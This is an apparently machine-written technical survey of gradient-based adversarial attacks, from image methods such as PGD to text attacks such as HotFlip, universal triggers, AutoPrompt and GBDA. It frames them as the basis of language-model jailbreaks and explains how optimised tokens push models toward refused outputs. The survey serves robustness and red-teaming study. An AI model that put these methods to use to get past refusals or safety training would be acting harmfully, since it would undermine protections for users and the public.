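# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on text: from image perturbations to language model jailbreaks

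## Gradient attacks on images, and how a language model reads text

A gradient-based adversarial attack is a method for finding an input that makes a neural network misbehave. The attacker expresses the misbehaviour as a number (the loss), calculates how the loss changes with each part of the input (the gradient), and changes the input to move the loss in the desired direction. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers from 2013 onwards and began applying it to text classifiers in 2016. Since 2023 they have also used it on chat models to get answers to requests the models were trained to refuse.

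Gradient attacks suit images because each pixel is a number that can be changed slightly. Text is made of items from a fixed list, so it can't be changed gradually in the same way. For example, the list has no item halfway between "cat" and "car".

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, give two reasons for studying such attacks. One is to learn what a real adversary could do. The other is to measure how badly a system can behave in the worst case, whether or not anyone would attack it.

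### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model that handled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give x + r that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss. This worked on every image they tried. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the pictures hardly readable, yet the classifier still got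 51% of them right, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper way to get a good direction, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL has one derivative per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative. So every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

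The one-step attack computes the gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the input through the network's layers to compute the output and the loss. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every value along the way, including the pixels.

To explain why such a small change has such a large effect, Goodfellow and colleagues started from a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, even though each input moves by only ε. An image of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 inputs. With ε = 0.007, which in their example on photographs was the smallest step an 8-bit image can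 record, the total moves by nearly 1,900 times the average weight magnitude. They argued that common neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their attack with ε = 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

### Projected gradient descent

A single large step trusts the gradient over a long distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead took many steps of one unit on the 0–255 pixel scale, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping each pixel value back to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from a random point near the image and made it the standard test under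 the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π returns the result to the nearest allowed point, where "allowed" means within ε of the original in every pixel value. (The name speaks of descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows one step with those settings applied to four invented pixel values.

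| Original | Allowed range | Current value | Derivative of the loss | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | +0.03 | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 56 to 72 | 60 | −0.002 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 200 | +0.4 | 202 | 202 |
| 253 | 245 to 255 | 254 | +0.01 | 256 | 255 |

The value that began at 120 can change by at most 8, so projection returns it to 128. Projection also caps the value that began at 253 at the top of the pixel scale. The derivatives differ by a factor of 200, but every value moves by 2 before projection because the step uses only each derivative's sign.

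The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the maxima were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, which made PGD useful for testing defences too. A CIFAR10 network that they had trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten points compared with twenty-step PGD.

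All of this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can run the backward pass. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that this assumption is realistic even for hidden models, because an attacker can query the hidden model to train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the hidden model.

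### What PGD relies on

PGD works as well as it does on images because four things hold there.

1. Small steps are possible. A derivative describes the loss close to the current point, and is a poor guide further off. Strictly speaking a stored pixel value is a whole number, so images are discrete too. But Carlini and Wagner could ignore this, optimise as if pixel values were continuous, and round at the end. Rounding moves a value by at most half a unit, against a typical budget of 8.

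2. Every point near the input is itself a valid input. Any grid of numbers between 0 and 255 is an image, if perhaps an ugly one. This is also why the projection is trivial: it clips each number separately.

3. A norm bounds how visible the change is. A norm is a measure of size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L0 counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner grant that none of them matches human perception perfectly. The bound also has to be tight to mean anything: Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every value by more than half the scale can turn any picture into uniform grey.

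4. The loss tracks the attacker's goal. With ten classes, once the correct label's probability falls below one tenth (a loss above 2.30) some other label must have more, and the classifier is wrong. While that probability stays above one half (a loss below 0.69) the classifier is right. In between it could go either way, and Carlini and Wagner closed the gap with objectives that reach zero exactly when the classifier outputs the label they want.

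### From text to vectors and back

A language model receives text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens. Vocabularies range from about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Under Pressure*). Each token has a number, its place in the vocabulary, but token 501 need not resemble token 502. Adding 1 to a token's number, the analogue of a small change to a pixel, would therefore replace a word with an arbitrary other one.

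The model therefore turns each token into a vector. Write V for the size of the vocabulary and d for the length of the vectors, typically some thousands. The embedding matrix E has V rows and d columns, and the row that belongs to a token is that token's embedding. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the weights. A one-hot vector o has V entries, with a one at the chosen token and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by it picks out the right row:

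e = Eᵀo

In practice a program just looks the row up. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) counts the operations: n·V·d for n tokens by multiplication, n·d by lookup. The result is identical, but the multiplication has a derivative with respect to o and the lookup has none with respect to a token number, which is why attackers write it the long way. (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) has tokens as columns instead of rows, which only moves the transpose.)

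The embeddings then pass through the model's layers, which mix in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, a second matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into V scores called logits. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). This distribution is the model's prediction of the next token. To produce text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

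During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position, not just the last. An attacker who fixes the reply in advance can therefore get the probability of each token in the reply from a single forward pass over the prompt and reply, without generating any text. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

### Chat templates, refusals and jailbreaks

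A model trained only to predict the next token of internet text is a poor assistant. It may well continue a question with another question, since such text contains few instructions followed by answers. Developers therefore train it further. As Carlini and colleagues summarise, they use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of tasks described as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers it towards replies that human raters prefer. When raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the model learns to refuse, which means that after a harmful request it assigns most of the probability to openings like "I'm sorry".

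This training depends on a chat template. The application puts special tokens around each message to mark whose turn it is, and adds a marker after the user's latest message to open the model's turn. The user can write anything inside the message but cannot alter the markers or the earlier conversation. An attacker therefore doesn't control the last tokens before the reply. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks become much easier with that control, which earlier work had allowed.

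A jailbreak is a text input that bypasses a language model's safeguards so that the model produces content it should have withheld. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this definition. The attacker is the user, unlike in a prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that an honest user's assistant will process.

Two of the four things PGD relies on, the norm limit and the differentiable loss, seem not to carry over well to jailbreaks. Image attacks need a norm limit because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. A language model should not give a harmful answer to any prompt, so Rando and colleagues see no meaningful limit on how much an attacker may change the prompt. The attacker also has no one to hide the changes from.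 If anything, the lack of a limit makes the attack easier. The lack of a suitable loss makes it harder. There is no formula for "harmful" to differentiate, so attackers have to raise the probability of something that only tends to accompany success, such as the opening words of a compliant reply.

### The gradient at a one-hot vector

What does a backward pass give for text? Take one position in the prompt, with one-hot vector o and embedding e = Eᵀo. The backward pass delivers g, the gradient of the loss with respect to e, a list of d numbers. To go one step further back, write out entry j of the embedding:

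eⱼ = Σᵥ oᵥEᵥⱼ

Its derivative with respect to oᵥ is Eᵥⱼ, so by the chain rule

∂L/∂oᵥ = Σⱼ gⱼEᵥⱼ

This is the dot product of g with the embedding of token v. Stacking the results for all V tokens gives

∇ₒL = E g

the embedding matrix times the gradient at the embedding. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, including all those that are not in the prompt.

In a toy case with d = 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "car". The prompt has "cat" in this position, and the backward pass returns g = (0.5, −1). The three entries of E g are then 0.5, −0.2 and −1.1. The estimated change in loss from replacing "cat" is the new token's entry minus the entry for "cat", which gives −0.7 for "dog" and −1.6 for "car". An attacker who wants a low loss would try "car". HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, ranks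 its swaps by these differences.

These estimates may be inaccurate. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that the estimates assume the loss is close to linear around the current input and the rest of the input stays fixed. They think both assumptions are probably false in most cases, though searches that use the estimates usually succeed on the kinds of model they survey.

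In a pixel attack, the remedy would be a shorter step. One per cent of the way from "cat" to "car" is the vector (0.984, 0.008). The model's layers can compute a loss from this vector, but it is not a row of E, so no typed text produces it. Valid inputs are far apart, and a small step from one lands on a point that is not a valid input. Attacks from 2024 onwards that run PGD on token weights deliberately pass through such mixtures, and must convert them back to actual tokens at the end.

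### The size of the search and the price of a pass

An attacker who can choose 20 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings, which is too many to try them all. But size alone doesn't make text hard to attack. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with ε = 8 each can take up to 17 whole-number values, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. PGD searches this far larger space in a few dozen steps at most, because the gradient remains a usable guide throughout.

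In text, the natural small change is to replace one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token string allows 20 × 31,999 such changes, or about 640,000. Measuring the effect of one change exactly takes one forward pass. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes roughly 2 × N × L arithmetic operations, for a model with N weights and an input of L tokens, and that a backward pass takes about twice as many. For a model with 7 billion weights and a prompt of 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.4 trillion operations, so testing all 640,000 changes would take about 9 × 10¹⁷. One forward and one backward pass together take 4.2 trillion operations, the same as measuring three changes exactly, and give an estimate of the effect of all 640,000.

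## Scoring token swaps with gradients, 2017 to 2020

In *HotFlip*, first posted in December 2017, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) built an attack on text classifiers around this estimate. They wrote that most earlier attacks on text used heuristics rather than the model's weights.

### How HotFlip scores a swap

The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation. When a token with embedding e′ replaces one with embedding e, the predicted change is

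L(e′) − L(e) ≈ g · (e′ − e)

where g is the gradient of the loss at e. In one-hot terms, the swap is a vector with −1 at the old token, +1 at the new one and zeros elsewhere. An attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong uses the loss on the correct label and looks for the largest increase. An attacker who wants a particular output uses the loss on that output and looks for the largest decrease.

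Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that read text one character at a time, so the "vocabulary" is an alphabet. The search has three steps:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current text, which gives the one-hot gradient at every character position.
2. For each position and each character of the alphabet, subtract the current character's entry from the new one's to get the predicted change in loss.
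3. Make the most promising change and start again from the altered text, up to a budget of r changes.

The attack can use beam search, which keeps several altered texts at each step rather than only the best one, and computes a new gradient for each. The number of texts kept, b, is the beam width. HotFlip scores a sequence of changes by adding up their predicted effects, each computed from the text just before that change. A search for r changes takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every possible change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text times the size of the alphabet, which is a factor of 14,000 for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

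HotFlip also treats insertions and deletions as flips. Inserting a character pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so it counts as a flip at every place that shifts. An edit made of N flips has a change vector of length √(2N), and HotFlip divides the predicted effect by this length to compare edits of different sizes.

### Results on characters and on words

The main target was a neural network that sorts news articles from the AG's News dataset into four classes. The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, but it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to alter the meaning. A beam search of width 10 fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. At a 50% confidence threshold, it changed 4.18% of the characters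 on average. In one article about Soweto, replacing the "d" in "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. A greedy search, which keeps only one text at each step, did worse, especially at high confidence, and random character changes did worse still.

The changes had little effect on human accuracy. Crowd workers who classified the articles had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions.

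Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained classifiers on altered articles to see whether this would protect them.

| Added to the training data | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Adversarial noise on the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip character flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Of these methods, adding noise to the embeddings is the closest to how Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers, but it helped less than using actual character flips. Even so, the classifier remained vulnerable, since the attack still worked 69% of the time. To save time, training used a weaker version of the attack that computed a single gradient and made all its flips at once, while testing used the full beam search.

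Swapping words worked far less often than swapping characters. A misspelt word usually keeps its meaning, but changing "good" to "bad" in a film review reverses the review, and the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore restricted the swaps they used against a word-level sentiment classifier. The two words had to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their embeddings (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way). They also excluded common function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. In one, "terrific" replaced "good" in a review that was otherwise very negative.

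The 2% figure is weak evidence about the gradient estimate, because the rules removed nearly all the candidates before the estimate was used to rank them. Ebrahimi and colleagues thought characters were also easier to attack because a character-level model computes a vector for any string, so a typo can move a word's vector close to that of an unrelated word. Adding an exclamation mark inside "past" gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was "pasturing". A word-level model maps every unknown string to the same "unknown" token.

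### A swap the estimate gets wrong

The estimate is exact only if the loss is linear in the embedding. Suppose that the current embedding is (0, 0) and that the true loss is

L(e) = g · e + 1.5‖e‖², with g = (1, −2)

The second term has zero gradient at (0, 0), so the backward pass returns g. The attacker wants a low loss and has three tokens to choose from.

| Embedding of the new token | Predicted change, g · e | Omitted term, 1.5‖e‖² | True change |
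|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The estimate ranks (0, 2) first, although it is the worst of the three. Moving towards it does lower the loss at first, by about 0.67 a third of the way there, at (0, 0.67). An image attack could stop there, but a text attack has to go all the way to a token. The predicted change grows in proportion to the distance, while the omitted term grows with its square. Where the loss curves upwards, as it does here, the estimate therefore makes distant tokens look better than they are.

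A remedy that takes fairly little compute is to use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist, then measure the true loss of each candidate with a forward pass. With a shortlist of the top two predictions, the attacker picks (−0.5, 0.5) and the loss falls by 0.75. The less accurate the estimate, the longer the shortlist has to be. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, later found in attacks on document search that the top prediction was the best swap only 9% of the time, while the top ten included it 58% of the time.

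### One phrase for many inputs

HotFlip finds a separate set of changes for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for one short phrase, called a trigger, that would produce a chosen prediction when added to any input in a dataset. Finding a trigger requires white-box access to a model, but whoever finds it can share it with people who don't have that access.

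The attack minimises the average loss on the target prediction ỹ over many texts t:

minimise over triggers: E_t [ L(ỹ, f(trigger; t)) ]

Here f is the model and E_t means the average over texts. The search starts by putting a placeholder trigger, such as "the the the", in front of every text in a batch. The backward pass gives a gradient at each trigger position for each text, and the average of these gradients over the texts replaces g in HotFlip's formula. Ranking the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than a forward pass through any of the attacked models.

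Wallace and colleagues then went through the trigger's positions from left to right. At each position, they shortlisted the tokens with the best predicted loss (20, for example), computed the true loss of each resulting trigger on the batch, and kept the best few triggers. This greatly improved the results. He and Glass (2018) had suggested a similar method in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*.

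They also tried a version of PGD on the trigger, taking a small gradient step from each token's embedding and then moving to the nearest embedding of an actual token. They abandoned it because it converged more slowly than the Taylor estimate. One likely reason is that after a small step, the nearest token is often still the original one, so moving to it undoes the whole step. With images, clipping a pixel undoes only the part of the step that leaves the allowed range.

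The triggers worked on four kinds of task, though the gradient deserves more of the credit on some than on others.

The search, which excluded words that express sentiment, returned the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

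**Inference.** The SNLI dataset consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, adding the word "nobody" to it cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models, one of which was not used in the search. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset, and Wallace and colleagues found that they could pick words by this association alone, without using a gradient. Adding "no" cut one model's accuracy to 2.26%.

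On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, a model answers a question by picking out a span of words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues fixed a false answer, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and optimised the tokens around it. The model they attacked gave that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, and the attack did about as well on "who" and "when" questions. The false answer alone did much worse, and surrounding it with words chosen by association helped only slightly, so the search was useful here. On three other models, the same triggers succeeded between 4% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question.

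**Text generation.** This experiment is the closest to a later jailbreak. The target was the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million weights), a language model from 2019. Text generation has no label to aim for, so Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made them more probable. The model only had to write something similar to the statements. With the resulting six-token trigger, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2 of 100 for the most suggestive of the six tokens alone. The trigger worked almost as well on a version of GPT-2 three times the size. But as Carlini and colleagues note, GPT-2 had no chatbot or alignment training, so the attack had no refusals to overcome.

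### AutoPrompt

Jailbreak researchers later adopted a method from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to find out what a language model had learned in training. The usual test was to have the model fill in a blank in a sentence. But *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had explained that a model might fail on "Obama is a _ by profession" and succeed on "Obama worked as a _", so any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. Shin and colleagues, two of whom had also written the trigger paper, used a gradient search to write the prompt.

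They worked with masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. A prompt consisted of the input, a few trigger tokens and a blank. For a film review, the probability of "positive" was the total probability that the model gave to a small set of words in the blank, such as "marvelous". The trigger tokens were the same for every input, and the search updated them one position at a time:

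1. On one batch of labelled examples, compute the gradient of log p(y | prompt), the log-probability of the correct label, with respect to the embedding at the chosen position.
2. Take the dot product of this gradient with every token's embedding, and keep the k tokens with the highest values. (The current token's own term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking can leave it out.)
3. Put each of the k tokens into the prompt in turn, measure the true probability of the correct labels on a second batch, and keep the best.

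Shin and colleagues used values of k from 10 to 100. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes and the batches are the same size, an update with k = 100 takes as much as 103 forward passes. Trying every token would take tens of thousands of forward passes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 jailbreak attack, uses the same procedure but draws candidates from all positions at once.

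The prompts AutoPrompt found were mostly gibberish. Its best prompt for classifying film reviews with RoBERTa, a model with 355 million weights, added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. This prompt reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a hand-written prompt and 96.7% for a version of RoBERTa trained specifically for the task. On LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, AutoPrompt's prompts led the smaller model BERT to rank the right answer first for 43.3% of the facts, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts and 34.1% for the best single prompts from the method of Jiang and colleagues.

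An optimised prompt can raise accuracy by encoding common answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show that the model had already stored more facts. Shin and colleagues therefore excluded proper nouns and any answers in the training data from the fact-retrieval prompts. They also tested whether BERT could extract a fact from a supplied sentence. BERT scored 90.7%, compared with 58.0% for a model built for the task. When they replaced the facts in the sentences with false ones, BERT fell to 56.4% while the other model scored 58.8%, which suggests that much of BERT's original score came from facts learned in training rather than from the sentences.

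On one dataset of paraphrases and another of inferences, neither the optimised prompts nor hand-written ones did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues called the method "sometimes brittle" and attributed this to its greedy search over a large discrete space. A failed search therefore couldn't show that the model lacked the knowledge, just as a failed jailbreak search doesn't show that no successful prompt exists.

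### What replaced the norm limit

HotFlip's budget of r changes is an L0 limit, so the norm constraint used for images carried over to text in a way, but it no longer guaranteed much. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so text has no real counterpart to a change too small to see. They sort the substitutes that researchers had tried into four kinds, illustrated with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

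- The meaning should stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day".
- The grammar should be no worse, which rules out "Shall I compares thee".
- The text should share most of its characters with the original, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- A reader should not suspect tampering, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee".

These limits are much harder to enforce than clipping a pixel. Many attacks checked meaning by the distance between word embeddings, but Roth and colleagues explain that words used in similar contexts have nearby embeddings, including opposites such as "east" and "west". Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms and do not use gradients. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for the first attack and 2.70 for the second, both below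 their proposed minimum of 4. When they tightened the first attack's checks to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

A text attack's success rate means little unless we know the constraints on the attack. The second of the two attacks searched better when both had the same constraints, although the first had seemed to search better because it reported more successes.

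Triggers had met only part of the standard. They left the original text intact, but they put obvious nonsense in front of it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) <!-- -->

 took up this weakness, and that paper's triggers both fooled classifiers and looked natural to human readers. The search for readable triggers has continued since, because simple heuristics easily detect ungrammatical ones, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out.

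Jailbreak research dropped the requirement, since a user who writes the prompt doesn't need to hide it from anyone. Carlini and colleagues did not try to keep their adversarial text meaningful, though they note that prompt injections may face stricter limits. In 2020, Morris and colleagues had noticed a similar exception for people who download an illegal copy of a document, who know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

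The choice of constraint also depends on the research question. He and Glass were studying what ordinary users might run into, so they restricted their search for malicious replies to inputs that real users would be likely to type. Carlini and colleagues wanted the worst case, so they counted any valid input. Every token in the vocabulary is then a candidate at every position the attacker controls, including the many tokens that HotFlip's word-level rules had excluded.

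## Continuous relaxations of text, 2021 to early 2023

HotFlip and AutoPrompt keep the input as actual text at every step and use the gradient only to rank possible swaps. A continuous relaxation instead replaces the choice of a token with something that can change gradually, such as a weight on every token in the vocabulary. The attacker can then take small gradient steps, as on an image, but has to turn the result back into tokens at the end.

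In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) presented what they called the first general-purpose gradient attack on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They wanted text attacks to match attacks on images, which could reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero on almost any task. BERT-Attack, a strong text attack that swaps words without using gradients, still left a BERT news classifier with 10.6% accuracy.

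### GBDA

Guo and colleagues called their method GBDA, for gradient-based distributional attack. For a text of n tokens, it keeps a table of numbers Θ with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Applying the softmax function to a row gives the probability of each token at that position. GBDA adjusts Θ so that texts drawn from these probabilities fool the classifier on average:

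minimise over Θ: E_z [ ℓ(z) ]

Here z is a text drawn from the probabilities and ℓ is the attack's loss.

Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing event, so a backward pass can't go through it. GBDA therefore gives the classifier a mixture of embeddings at each position, using a vector of weights π:

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

This is the multiplication by the embedding matrix from before, with π in place of the one-hot vector.

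The weights come from the Gumbel-softmax distribution, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) described in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The method adds a random number g = −log(−log u) to every score in the row, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. Picking the token with the highest noisy score would be the same as drawing a token from the softmax probabilities. Gumbel-softmax replaces this pick with a softmax at temperature T:

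π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

The noise doesn't depend on Θ, so the weights have a derivative with respect to Θ.

The temperature controls how close the mixture is to an actual token. For two tokens whose noisy scores differ by 1, the table gives the weight on the higher-scoring token and how fast that weight changes with the gap between the scores.

| Temperature | Weight on the leading token | Rate of change | Rate of change if the scores were equal |
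|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the mixture is practically a real token, but the gradient is tiny on most draws and very large on the few where the scores nearly tie, so an average over a handful of draws is very noisy. At a temperature of 10 the gradient is steady, but it is computed at a blend far from any token. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it during training, stopping short of zero.

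The noise also helps GBDA get started. Guo and colleagues initially set the original token's entry in Θ to 12 or 15 and every other entry to 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. Without noise, the gradient through a softmax this close to one-hot would be very small, a problem that *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ran into with a noise-free relaxation. With noise, other tokens occasionally get a large weight, and the gradient then shows whether they help.

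The full loss has three terms:

L(Θ) = E[ ℓ(π̃) + λ₁ · NLL(π̃) + λ₂ · (1 − R(x, π̃)) ]

The first term is a margin loss, which reaches zero once some wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by a chosen amount. The second term encourages fluency and is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a separate language model. The third penalises changes in meaning through R, the BERTScore. For each token of the original text x, BERTScore finds the best match in the altered text by comparing a language model's contextual vectors, then averages the similarities of these matches with more weight on rare tokens. All three terms can be computed on mixtures of tokens, so the attack can differentiate them together.

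Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps with ten noisy samples per step. They then sampled up to 100 actual texts from the probabilities and stopped at the first one that fooled the classifier. The whole process took about 20 seconds per text.

On four datasets of news articles, encyclopaedia entries and reviews, GBDA cut the accuracy of all three models it attacked from at least 87% to below 8%. The BERT news classifier's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 3.5%. On MNLI, an inference dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy fell to between 2.8% and 5.5% when the attack changed the second sentence, and to between 10.6% and 13.5% when it changed the first. Texts drawn from a table of probabilities optimised on GPT-2 also worked against BERT, cutting the news classifier's accuracy to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. The attacker only needed to see the labels BERT predicted.

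The fluency and similarity terms are penalties rather than hard limits, so some of these successes are doubtful. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence states that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official values "where available". GBDA changed the second from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which may well be correct for the new sentence. People given ten seconds to pick the altered snippet from a pair were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

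GBDA also has a small problem that image attacks don't have. It outputs tokens, but a user submits text, and the tokeniser may split that text differently. Guo and colleagues give the example of "jui" and "cy", which join to make "juicy", which the tokeniser then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. They calculated all their accuracies after retokenising the text.

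### Discretisation error

A low loss for a mixture of tokens doesn't guarantee a low loss for any text drawn from it. The discretisation error is the increase in loss when the mixture is converted back to tokens.

| Input | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Token B | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Token D | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.32 |
| Half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The best mixture is half A and half B, with a loss of 0, but the attack needs a single token. Keeping whichever token has slightly more weight gives A or B and raises the loss to 0.5, while D would have given 0.32. Sampling repeatedly from the weights, as GBDA does, doesn't help either, because the best mixture gives D no weight.

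Moving to the nearest embedding would pick D here, but only because the loss in this example is a distance. In a real model, the nearest tokens may have little to do with what a vector does. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) optimised continuous prompts, which are sequences of free vectors placed before the input, to make GPT-2 classify text. It added a penalty that pulled each prompt towards some unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. On film reviews, the prompts still reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without the penalty, although their nearest tokens matched the unrelated text almost word for word. The effect was stronger in larger models. This shows that a vector can be close to a token's embedding and have a completely different effect, but not how often ordinary optimisation produces such prompts, since the penalty was designed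 to produce them.

### Checking actual tokens along the way

Three later methods reduce the problem by consulting actual tokens during the search and not just at the end.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, adapted PGD to embeddings and called the result T-PGD. Their attacker takes gradients from a local BERT classifier and sees only the labels that the target model gives. Each step works as follows:

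1. Add a perturbation to the embeddings and run the result through most of the local model's layers.
2. Convert the resulting vectors to tokens with BERT's masked-language-model head, the part that BERT uses to predict hidden words. By this stage the vectors contain information about the context, so the head can choose words that fit it.
3. If the text is new and closer in meaning to the original than earlier candidates, try it on the target model.
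4. If it fails, take another gradient step from the perturbed embeddings, not from the embeddings of the decoded tokens.

The last step matters most because it lets small updates add up until the decoded word changes, unlike in the version of PGD that Wallace and colleagues tried on triggers.

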